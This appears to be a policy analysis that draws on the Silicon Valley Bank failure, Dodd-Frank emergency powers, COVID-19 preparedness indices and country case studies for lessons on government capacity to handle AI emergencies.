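Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The two amounts together were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. At Washington Mutual, a much larger lender that failed in 2008, customers had withdrawn $19 billion over 16 days.

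The Fed, SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own performance seven weeks after the bank failed. The review's *Executive Summary* blames the bank's managers first, then supervisors who underestimated the problems and acted too slowly, and finally the looser rules and less assertive supervision that followed a 2018 law.

Critics of staff cuts most often point out that the Fed's supervisory headcount fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent. Assets per supervisor therefore rose by about 41 percent, but consumer prices rose by about 22 percent over the same period, so the real increase was closer to 16 percent. The figures for SVB itself are more damning. The hours that supervisors planned to spend on it fell by over 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, while it was growing fast. A single examiner was responsible for reviewing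 its interest-rate risk, according to Kitco (2023), and in 2022 supervisors postponed a fuller review of that risk until the third quarter of 2023.

In March 2021 the San Francisco Fed formed a new team for SVB and increased the staff from about eight to 20. The team did not downgrade the bank until August 2022, 17 months later. Part of the delay arose because officials in Washington had allowed six extra months for the first ratings. But the new supervisors also needed time to get to know the bank, and they had inherited satisfactory ratings that were awkward to reverse so soon. So even in an established profession, a new team was slow to reach a firm judgement.

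Supervisors knew about many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing a formal agreement that would have required the bank to fix its weaknesses, but the bank failed before they delivered it. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021, supervisors dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

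No written policy required staff to hold back. If their account is right, this was the kind of structural deregulation that is hardest to see, because it changed how staff used their powers without removing any. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called such findings the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. Staff gave these interviews after the bank had failed, when they had reason to blame their superiors.

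Before SVB failed, the Federal Reserve rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the team that had taken over supervision of SVB. An office with high ratings may therefore still be slow to act when it matters. Reviews that the Federal Reserve commissioned after 2008 had already found that a culture of consensus caused delays, but it circulated them mostly internally and concentrated the reforms on the largest banks.

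Missing rules also mattered. Under the requirements in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17 percent short by February. It would have had to address the shortfall before the run. The Fed acknowledges that the bank might instead have changed its size or its foreign business to avoid those requirements.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argued that the Fed should have blamed inflation and its own interest rate increases instead of the 2018 reform. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors already had considerable tools but had aimed them at the wrong risks. The open findings partly support him, because many of them concerned computer systems and data. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) supported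 the central criticism that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth.

The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that its staff wrote with hindsight and in a hurry, and that the causes of a single failure are hard to separate. The studies of relocated and closed supervisory offices are much better evidence for a causal estimate. The SVB review is more useful for showing how a staffed office with legal powers can still fail to act.

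### The rescue of March 2023

California officials closed SVB on Friday 10 March. By Sunday evening the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC had guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed that weekend. They had also created an emergency programme to lend to healthy banks under pressure, as Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023) describes. It lent against government bonds at their face value, so a bank could raise cash without selling them at a loss.

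The officials used powers that already existed, so this weekend does not prove that governments can improvise. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the cheapest way, but the guarantee relied on an exception that Congress had written in 1991 for threats to the whole financial system. The funding programme relied on section 13(3). The agencies had thousands of staff, and many of their senior people had learned from 2008. Officials had to design the terms over the weekend, but unlike the Commerce Department in June 2026, they did not have to search for a legal basis.

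Congress could also copy one of the rescue's safeguards for AI. GAO must report to Congress each time the Treasury uses the exception, as FedFin (2023), a financial policy consultancy, notes. GAO can't prevent misuse, but officials know in advance that someone outside their agencies will examine what they did.

SVB was less prepared than the government. In 2022 it did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed, and it lacked the arrangements to pledge its assets quickly. The Fed thinks better preparation probably would not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

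### How Dodd-Frank changed emergency powers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 filled several of the gaps from 2008. It extended federal reporting requirements to much of the derivatives market. It also let the FDIC take over a large nonbank financial firm, sell or close its parts, and impose losses on its shareholders and creditors. Large firms must write "living wills", plans for how they could be wound down, and regulators can make a firm simplify its structure if its plan is inadequate. Bernanke thought these plans would give officials months to prepare for work they had tried to do in a weekend. He expected foreign operations to remain difficult, because one bank the Fed supervised had offices in 109 countries.

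The same act narrowed section 13(3). Under it, the Fed can now lend only through programmes open to a broad group of firms, may not lend to insolvent ones, and needs the treasury secretary's approval. The 2023 programme met these conditions because many banks could use it. A loan to one firm, like those for Bear Stearns and AIG, would now be illegal. Congress disliked the results of officials' improvisation, so it wrote a better procedure and limited the old power. With AI, it could do both or only limit officials' power.

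In written testimony quoted in beSpacific's *Fed Chairman Testifies on Causes of the Recent Financial and Economic Crisis*, Bernanke said that restrictions on assistance "will not be credible on their own", because few governments will accept devastating economic costs. For the same reason, he valued the new wind-down procedure, which gave officials another option. The procedure was not tested in 2023, because SVB was an insured bank that the FDIC could already take over, and its parent company went through ordinary bankruptcy.

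### Building after a crisis

The United States has built most of its capacity to prevent and manage financial crises after disasters. Congress created the Fed after the panic of 1907 and deposit insurance during the Depression. After the thrift crisis it passed rules for closing troubled banks early, and after 2008 it created a procedure for winding down large financial firms. The SEC's programme for supervising investment banks is an exception, but it was small and voluntary, and European pressure had helped to create it.

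CAISI's small budget under both presidents fits this pattern. If legislators usually wait for a disaster before acting, another president would probably not have persuaded them to fund a large AI institution by 2026.

Capacity built after a crisis can also weaken over time. The Fed expanded its supervision of banks after 2008, but the growth had stopped by 2016. The 2018 law raised the size at which the strictest standards applied automatically, and the Fed then raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. The Fed estimated that this change delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. The 2018 law came eight years after Dodd-Frank, and SVB failed five years later.

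Waiting for a crisis is a more dangerous way to learn about AI than about banking. Much of the damage in a financial crisis comes from panic, and a central bank can often stop a panic with a promise because it can create the money to keep it. The 2023 deposit guarantee worked partly because depositors who believed it had no reason to withdraw their money. A promise would not protect people from a stolen AI model that helps its users design a pathogen. Bank failures are also common enough that officials can apply the lessons of one to the next, whereas a second serious AI emergency may have little in common with the first.

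## Pandemic preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths across countries

The inquiries into the crises of 2008 and 2023 had no comparison group, but COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, so its outcomes can be compared across countries. In October 2019, shortly before it appeared, researchers published preparedness scores for 195 countries. If government capacity saves lives in an emergency, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths, other things being equal. Researchers have tested this many times and still disagree.

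### Preparedness on paper

The scores came from the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced its first edition, NTI's *GHS Index* (2019). That edition scored countries out of 100 in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, keeping international commitments, and "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence in government.

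Researchers for the Global Health Security Index answered 140 questions about each country using only open sources and data from international organisations, according to the Center for Health Security's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index finds no country is prepared for epidemics*. A country could therefore gain points for a published plan that its officials had never practised, and miss points for staff or stockpiles it had not disclosed.

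The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points. *The U.S. and COVID-19*, by the index's makers, later cautioned that the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. NTI's *Risky Business* adds that the United States ranked only 59th on political and socio-economic risks and scored zero for public confidence in government. A country can score zero on public confidence and still rank first because the overall score is an average, so good laboratories can offset low confidence. The revised index weights all categories equally by default, though users can choose their own weights (NTI, 2021).

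After the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic in west Africa, the World Health Organization (WHO) launched its own voluntary review, the Joint External Evaluation, which more than 100 countries have completed. It scores countries to help them find gaps and plan how to fill them, not to rank them. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, explain that NTI's index grew partly out of worries that the WHO scores relied on self-assessment and were hard to compare. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a 2020 study, found that the two sets of scores agree closely, with a correlation of 0.82.

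### Early results in the wrong direction

There was some reason to trust the index before the pandemic. Researchers writing for PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, had found that the share of deaths from communicable diseases was 4.8 percent lower for each 10-point rise in a country's score.

COVID-19 seemed to show the opposite, since countries with higher preparedness scores reported more deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for NTI's index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluations. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most tests of NTI's index published by 2022 had not found that higher scores went with better outcomes, and several had found the reverse.

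Timing is part of the explanation. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021, as one would expect if preparedness helped. The virus reached some well-connected countries first, so early death counts may reflect travel more than government preparedness.

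### How age and poor counting can hide a benefit

Countries with high scores also tend to be rich, with older populations and more complete death counts. To see how much this can matter, suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and only the one with the older population is prepared. Suppose also that preparedness cuts the death rate by a quarter at every age.

| | Prepared, older country | Unprepared, younger country |
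|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 5% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people under 65 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people aged 65 or over | 750 | 1,000 |
| Actual deaths | 18,000 | 9,750 |
| Share of deaths reported | all | half |
| Reported deaths | 18,000 | 4,875 |

The prepared country has almost four times as many reported deaths as the unprepared one, and nearly twice as many when unreported deaths are included. The benefit of preparedness appears only after adjusting for age. The prepared country has an older population, and would have had 24,000 deaths if its death rates at each age had matched the unprepared country's. It had 18,000, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.75, compared with 1 for the unprepared country.

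To get around unreliable counts, researchers use excess deaths, the number of deaths above what a country would have had in normal times. But many poor countries don't record all deaths, so researchers have to estimate the total with a statistical model, and different models give different results. If another model put the younger country's deaths at 4,875, its ratio would be 0.5, and preparedness would again look harmful. Much of the published disagreement depends on which model researchers choose.

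### Two worldwide studies

The best-known negative result is from Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. They studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's (IHME) estimates of infections and deaths. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude, population density and income, and adjusted fatality rates among those infected for age, body weight, smoking, income and other health risks. They then compared the adjusted rates with 12 measures of preparedness, including NTI's index, the WHO evaluations and the components of both. None had a meaningful association with either outcome. Burundi and the Dominican Republic, for example, had low preparedness scores but also low adjusted infection and fatality rates.

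Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion using excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They calculated the same kind of ratio as in the example above, using American death rates at each age as the standard. The correlation between a country's score and its excess death rate was 0.11 before the age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it. When they also adjusted for income, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79.

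Both studies used IHME's estimates, so the source of the data can't explain why they disagree. They may disagree partly because they handled income differently. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from the death and infection rates before they looked at preparedness. Since rich countries are usually better prepared, this probably also removed some of any benefit of preparedness. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this problem by putting income and preparedness into the same calculation.

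However, Ledesma and colleagues' result disappeared when they replaced IHME's estimates of excess deaths with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries with preparedness scores below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on official counts, and a study in Zambia did find that actual COVID-19 deaths were ten times the reported number. Their explanation is reasonable, but IHME also had to model deaths in nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. If its model predicts more deaths where health care is poor, that could account for some of the link between preparedness and deaths.

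The statistics are also less secure than the abstract suggests. Because Ledesma and colleagues were testing 57 measures, they counted a result as significant only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 0.09 percent of the time. After allowing for income, the overall score missed that limit, at 0.15 percent. A single test planned in advance wouldn't need so strict a limit, so this weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it. Three of the eight authors work for NTI, and a fourth helped to lead the index. These ties are no reason to dismiss the study, especially since the team published the tests that went against them.

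### Which parts of the score mattered

The overall score combines capacities that a health ministry can build with characteristics of a whole society. Ledesma and colleagues also tested each part separately. A negative number in their results means that a higher score was associated with fewer deaths.

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths | Change in the death ratio per 5 points, allowing for income |
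|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 |
| Control of antimicrobial resistance | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Practising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Government effectiveness stands out, and its broader category, risk environment, was the only one linked to deaths in all three sets of estimates. Emergency planning had a weak link that barely differed from zero. Drills, epidemiologists and emergency operations had no clear link, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit, especially for drills.

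The result for antimicrobial resistance is a reason to treat the other rows with caution. Tracking drug-resistant bacteria should have done little against a new virus, yet before the adjustment for income it predicted deaths much better than the number of epidemiologists did, probably because rich, well-run countries do more of it. Adjusting for income cut its apparent effect by almost half but left the effect of the epidemiology workforce about the same. This slightly supports the view that specialist staff matter, but neither estimate clearly differs from zero.

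### Newer studies

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so they did not have to rely on modelled counts. They compared each country's deaths in each pandemic year with the number expected from its earlier trend, which also removes part of the effect of age. Across all 59 countries, those with higher preparedness scores tended to have lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link mostly faded within advanced economies alone and within emerging economies alone. They conclude that the index works better as a marker of a country's general strength than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. However, splitting such a small sample makes a modest benefit easy to miss, and higher scores for early detection and risk environment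 were still clearly linked to fewer deaths in 2021.

*Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025) tested NTI's index alongside dozens of other possible explanations. The method tries many combinations of explanations and favours those that keep appearing in the models that fit best. For deaths in 2020, the rule of law and control of corruption stood out, and Brown and colleagues did not emphasise the index. Countries with sea borders also did better, perhaps because quarantine is easier to enforce at a port than along a land border. But the paper used the WHO's death estimates, and Ledesma and colleagues had also found no link between the index and deaths using those estimates.

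Headley and colleagues studied whether countries kept vaccinating children during the pandemic, rather than how many people died of COVID-19. Among the 22 countries that scored 57 or more on the index, average coverage fell from 92.9 percent before the pandemic to 92.2 percent in 2021. In the other countries it fell from 86.3 to 82.2 percent. The difference between those changes is 3.4 percentage points, but after allowing for income and region it was only 1.2. They chose the cutoff of 57 by trying one score after another until a protective effect appeared, which makes a chance finding more likely. The index's measure of environmental risks had more than twice the apparent effect of emergency planning. Environmental risks are hard to see as a form of preparedness, so the results may still reflect other differences between countries.

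### Trust as a rival explanation

Bollyky and colleagues found that preparedness scores did not predict infection rates, but that countries where more people trusted the government, or one another, had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40 percent. Trust had no clear link with the share of infected people who died. That makes sense if trust reduces infections mainly by making people more willing to keep their distance or get vaccinated, and vaccination rates were higher in high-trust countries that had enough vaccine.

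The 40 percent figure deserves caution. Low trust in other people is correlated with inequality and corruption, either of which could be the real cause. Some trust surveys also date from as late as 2021, so some answers may reflect how well a government had already handled the pandemic. Results also vary with the measure of trust. Ledesma and colleagues found no link between deaths and trust in health advice after adjusting for income, but they did find a link between deaths and public confidence in government.

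Trust and capacity may also depend on each other. People have more reason to trust a competent health agency, and a competent agency achieves little if nobody follows its advice. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the scores on these grounds. They see capacity as necessary but not sufficient, and think the scores failed to predict deaths largely because they miss political leadership and trust. They would keep the scores as a way to find gaps, partly because countries can hold one another to promises to build laboratories but not to promises of good leadership. This is a good defence of the scores as checklists. But the claim that capacity is necessary but not sufficient is hard to disprove if poor leadership can explain any well-prepared country that does badly. Low-scoring countries that did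 well are a better test. Burundi's record counts against the claim, unless its low infection rate is partly due to undercounting.

### Useless, badly measured or unused

Preparedness scores could fail to predict deaths for at least three reasons. The capacity may be useless, the scores may measure it badly, or governments may have had it and failed to use it. The adjusted studies provide some evidence against the first explanation, because correcting for age and under-reporting moved the results toward what we would expect if preparedness reduced deaths. They don't rule it out, because the result depends on which death estimates are right.

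Bad measurement and lack of use both fit the finding that government effectiveness predicts deaths better than plans do. An effective government is more likely to have the staff and equipment that its documents describe, and to use them. The United States is some evidence for lack of use, because its laboratories and scientists were real. It still had the highest preparedness score in 2021, but it ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted excess deaths, with first being the lowest. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting state policies, mixed messages and rules that delayed testing.

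None of these studies shows what happens when one government builds or cuts its own capacity, which is what the dispute over AI policy is about. Countries with different scores also differ in many other ways. The before-and-after studies of bank examiners are much better evidence of the effect of such changes.

### Counting AI preparedness

The United States would have scored fairly well in June 2026 on an AI preparedness index built like NTI's. CAISI had skilled testers and agreements with the leading developers, the Commerce Department had export powers, and a presidential order had just called for a framework. Yet the warning about Fable 5 reached the White House almost by chance, and CAISI's work seems to have had little influence on the decision.

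The 2023 order's hiring targets and the proposed reporting rule were also capacity on paper, as are the items in the administration's Action Plan. Both critics and defenders of the 2025 policy can overestimate government capacity by assuming these measures would work fully in practice. Staff, laws and plans are still worth counting, because an office needs testers to run tests. But they indicate roughly the most a government could do, and the pandemic studies suggest that many governments do much less.

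Trust would probably matter in an AI emergency too. Slowing a virus takes the cooperation of millions of people, whereas containing a dangerous model might depend on a few companies. The most important trust could then be between developers and officials, which counts of staff or statutes would not measure. It would depend on whether a company expects a fair hearing if it reports a problem, and whether officials believe what it tells them.

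A more useful measure would time the government on a realistic task. An outside researcher could, without notice, report an invented flaw in a model, and auditors could record how long the report took to reach a qualified evaluator, how long the evaluator took to judge it, and whether anyone with the power to act read the result. NTI's index also gave credit for drills, but it relied on public documents, which are more likely to show that a drill took place than how well it went. An unannounced test would show whether a warning could reach the president, though not how the president would behave in a real emergency.

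## What prepared and unprepared governments did in the COVID-19 pandemic

Case histories follow a particular test, law or stockpile from the years before the pandemic to its use in 2020, so, unlike preparedness scores, they can show why a government with good laboratories responded badly. They are poor evidence of how many lives a measure saved, because countries also differed in other ways, such as how willing people were to wear masks. The cases of the United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the Operation Warp Speed vaccine programme differ in how early preparations began, how much governments improvised, how well the preparations suited COVID-19 and whether governments used them.

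| Case | Lead time | Improvisation | Fit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tests and supplies | Weeks for a test, years for a stockpile | Failed at first | Partly built for bioterrorism | Plans and warnings mostly ignored |
| South Korean testing and tracing | Just over a year | Little needed | Close | Immediate |
| British planning | Strategy in place since 2011 | Mass testing started almost from nothing | Poor | Abandoned almost at once |
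| Operation Warp Speed | Many years for the science, weeks for the programme | Fast for vaccines, slower for delivery | Good | Immediate |

### The United States

In May 2018 John Bolton, then President Trump's national security adviser, merged the White House directorate for global health security into a larger group that also dealt with weapons proliferation. The directorate's head left, and nobody took over the job. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under President Obama, later argued that its absence slowed the response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who led the merged group for a time, replied that the merger had ended duplication and that the work had continued.

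The dispute is hard to settle, partly because the president was still informed after the merger. The White House knew about the virus in January 2020 and restricted travel from China at the end of that month. An official whose only job was pandemics might have pressed the agencies harder in February, when testing stalled, but that is a guess. The handling of the Obama administration's pandemic playbook, a guide to the first decisions in an outbreak, is better evidence of neglect. According to a commentary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), the next administration was briefed on the playbook in its first year and then forgot about it.

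The mask shortage had older causes. During the 2009 flu pandemic, officials released about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, from the national stockpile. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced them. Congress gave the stockpile limited money, and its managers spent much of it on drugs and vaccines against anthrax and smallpox. By early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95s. Refilling it would have helped less than critics often suppose. The health department estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion masks in a year of severe pandemic, and at that rate 85 million would have lasted about nine days. That would have helped hospitals, but only a large increase in production could have met the need, and much of the world's production was in China.

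The health department had practised for a very similar pandemic. Between January and August 2019 it ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with a dozen states about a new flu virus that travellers brought from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of protective equipment that American factories could not make up. The first cases in Wuhan appeared about two months later. The government could have settled who was in charge by then, although even a determined government could not have built much new manufacturing. Instead, the president first put the health secretary in charge, then moved the job to the vice president in late February 2020.

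The failure of the first federal test probably did more harm, and it happened at a large, established agency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) assigned the test to its Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Lab, which had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), this research laboratory had no procedures for manufacturing test kits. CDC's influenza laboratory, which produced a flu test every year, had the procedures and experienced staff. On 15 January the lead scientist asked for about 20 more people, mainly from the influenza division, and got about 13, some part-time. Colleagues remembered the scientist calling other parts of the agency to plead for help.

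CDC was also short of laboratory space. Another of its laboratories normally avoided making test ingredients and viral material at the same time, because one could contaminate the other. Outside manufacturers could not supply the viral material for at least two weeks, so the laboratory agreed to make both. CDC then sent out kits before it had finished checking their quality, and within days some public health laboratories reported that they could not get the kits to work. CDC's investigators never established whether contamination or some other error caused the problem. The agency released a working kit in late February. CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients until public health laboratories could verify the kit.

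An internal review, described in KQED's *CDC Report*, found that officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway. More staff would not necessarily have prevented that decision. BuzzFeed News, working from internal documents, blamed Congress, CDC's leaders and several administrations for neglecting the agency's laboratories for decades. That neglect explains why the laboratory was so small, but CDC employed people with the skills the laboratory needed and had no process for moving them there. Thrift regulators in 1986 did have a way to borrow staff from other districts, and it worked within weeks.

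Hospitals and universities might have filled the gap, but the Food and Drug Administration required emergency authorisation before they could use their own tests, and relaxed this rule only on 29 February. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) traces part of the problem to the law's origins. Congress created emergency authorisation in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly so that officials could give unlicensed drugs and vaccines to large numbers of people after an attack. Later revisions extended it to natural outbreaks but kept the emphasis on treatment, so it was less suited to starting mass testing quickly.

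Of these failures, only the 2018 merger was clearly a cut by the administration in office, and its effect is the least certain. The stockpile ran down under two presidents, and CDC's laboratories had been weak for much longer. The delay in testing came mostly from agencies that had money and staff but lacked suitable procedures. COVID-19 therefore supports the claim that governments of both parties neglect preparedness more strongly than the claim that recent cuts leave a country unprepared.

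### South Korea

Kim points out that the United States and South Korea authorised their first COVID-19 test kits on the same day, 4 February 2020. Three days later, 47 medical institutions in South Korea were using authorised kits, and the country's capacity was rising from 2,000 tests a day to 20,000. South Korea owed much of this speed to steps it took after a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease.

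That outbreak began with a businessman who visited three hospitals before anyone suspected MERS. It infected 186 people and killed 38. Five patients infected 153 of the others, so finding such people early would have prevented most of the outbreak. But the government was slow to find them. According to *Infectious disease-related laws*, MERS was not on the legal list of infectious diseases when doctors confirmed the first cases. Private laboratories also had no approved test, and officials lost time determining which unapproved tests were accurate enough.

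Medical experts who met in July 2015 called for South Korea to adopt emergency authorisation on the US model, but the government designed its version for diagnostic tests, which it had lacked during the MERS outbreak. It first used the new power in August 2016, just over a year after the outbreak.

Practice made South Korea much faster at expanding testing. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that during the Zika outbreak of 2016, officials took about 60 days to authorise tests, recruit private laboratories and get them working. In 2020 the same steps took 10 days. Officials began on 28 January, when only four people had tested positive. They published their own testing method as a reference for manufacturers, compared each company's product with it, and made every laboratory pass a proficiency test. Park and colleagues work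 for the Korean disease agency, so they are describing their own employer's success. But they acknowledge that it might not be repeatable, because the COVID-19 and Zika tests used the same basic technique and Korean companies made the kits. The work would have taken longer with an unfamiliar kind of pathogen or imported tests.

South Korea's contact tracing also relied on legal changes made after MERS. Korean privacy law normally requires officials to get consent or a court warrant before collecting data such as a phone's location. Ko, Park and Lim (2022) explain in *Data Governance and Trust* that legislators let health officials override this requirement in an outbreak. Officials could also obtain card payment records, public transport records and security camera footage, and nobody could opt out.

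The computer system that combined phone and payment data started only on 26 March 2020, when the first wave had largely passed. Officials had built it quickly by adapting software from "smart city" projects. According to *Policy Review and Modeling Analysis of Mitigation Measures*, investigators traced 59,073 contacts of 5,706 patients between 20 January and 27 March, so they did nearly all of that work before the system started. Legal authority and trained investigators seem to have mattered more than the software in the first wave.

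South Koreans lost privacy in exchange. Another provision from 2015 required officials to publish where infected people had been. Legislators passed it a month after its introduction, with little time to discuss the consequences. In *Too Much Information*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020) examined the published records of 970 patients in seven cities. More than 70 percent of the records disclosed something about where the patient lived or worked, and 48.7 percent revealed a relationship with someone else. Even without an address, a reader could work out roughly where a patient lived if the record showed a five-minute walk home from a particular shop. Some records also revealed a patient's religion. The national human rights commission objected, and the disease agency issued stricter guidelines in March and April 2020, but Jung and colleagues found they had only a limited effect.

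South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled in April 2024 that officials could lawfully collect the names, addresses, phone numbers and locations of people who had spent more than 30 minutes in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, according to the database Covid and Constitutionalism. The government had stopped using the most intrusive methods by then. It suspended its extensive tracking of patients in April 2022, according to *Differential impacts of health systems and sociocultural environment on vulnerable populations*.

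South Korea was far from perfectly prepared. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts thought the work after MERS had not gone far enough, because the government had neither built specialised hospitals nor made the disease agency independent. Contact tracing broke down in Daegu, the centre of the first wave, because there were too many cases. The emergency law covered only medical devices, so the government could not use it to authorise new vaccines, and Kim notes that South Korea was slow to authorise them for mass use.

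By 1 September 2021 South Korea had recorded 2,292 COVID-19 deaths, or about 44 per million people. Nobody knows how much of this success came from the laws passed after MERS. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* notes that the public also remembered MERS and was relatively willing to follow health advice, and that many people already wore masks against air pollution.

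### The United Kingdom

Britain had a national pandemic strategy, but the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the country's public inquiry, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. Officials believed they could adapt it to other diseases, or as they put it, "ready for flu, ready for anything".

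The strategy also had the wrong aim. Its planners assumed that they could not stop a new virus from spreading, that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 percent of those people would die. With Britain's population in 2020, this meant

67 million × 50% × 2.5% = 837,500 deaths.

Being well prepared meant being able to manage that many deaths rather than prevent them. The strategy contained nothing about suppressing the virus, which the government tried to do from March 2020, so officials had to work out the law and consequences of a lockdown during the emergency. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger error than planning for flu. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, which gave him a motive to blame the doctrine he had inherited, but Hallett's reading of the strategy supports him.

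Britain had some of the right capacity, but on too small a scale. A health service programme for rare and dangerous infections routinely used testing, contact tracing and isolation. Nobody had planned to do this for the whole country, because the people planning for small outbreaks worked separately from those planning for flu. Hallett received no adequate explanation for this gap.

Britain held a pandemic exercise called Cygnus in 2016. By 2019 the follow-up work was two years behind schedule, and it slipped further when the government turned to planning for a no-deal Brexit, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. But finishing the work on time might not have helped much against COVID-19, because Cygnus was about flu too and the result might mostly have been a better flu plan.

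Several senior officials told the inquiry that they now preferred general capabilities to detailed plans for one disease. One example is a "hibernated" study, which scientists design in advance and start as soon as an outbreak begins. Britain spent only about £3.8 million on nine of these between 2009 and January 2020. For AI, the equivalent would be evaluators who can examine an unfamiliar model. The advice is good, but general capability is hard to check in advance, since "ready for flu, ready for anything" was also a claim to have it.

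Hallett wrote that better preparation might have reduced the harm to people and the financial cost. Her caution is appropriate because the inquiry had no comparison group.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have 300 million doses of vaccine by the following January. Regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Earlier vaccines had usually taken many years to develop.

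The government's main improvisation was to pay for large-scale vaccine production while trials continued. Companies normally wait for trial results first, because a failed trial would make the doses worthless. The government took on that risk and backed several vaccines of different types in case some failed. Pfizer turned down federal money for development but had an advance order worth $1.95 billion. Officials put the programme together within weeks and chose a former drug company executive and an army general to lead it jointly.

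Government researchers had studied the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS for years before the pandemic, and had learned how to hold a key protein in the shape that best provokes an immune response. They worked with Moderna to design a vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genome, and began the first human trial on 16 March, two months before Operation Warp Speed existed. A federal office created in 2006 already awarded contracts for emergency medicines, and researchers could use trial networks built for HIV. The Defense Production Act, which the government later used to survey AI developers, let officials put vaccine makers ahead of other customers for scarce supplies.

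Kim argues that the American emergency authorisation law was slow to expand testing but allowed mass vaccination promptly, because Congress had written it with mass treatment in mind. South Korea's law, written for diagnosis, worked better for testing than for vaccination. A government can therefore be well prepared for one part of an emergency and badly prepared for another.

Vaccine delivery went less well than development. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. The programme had left the last step largely to state and local health departments, which had little money for it. Although vaccine development was a very successful improvisation, about 300,000 Americans had died by the time vaccinations began.

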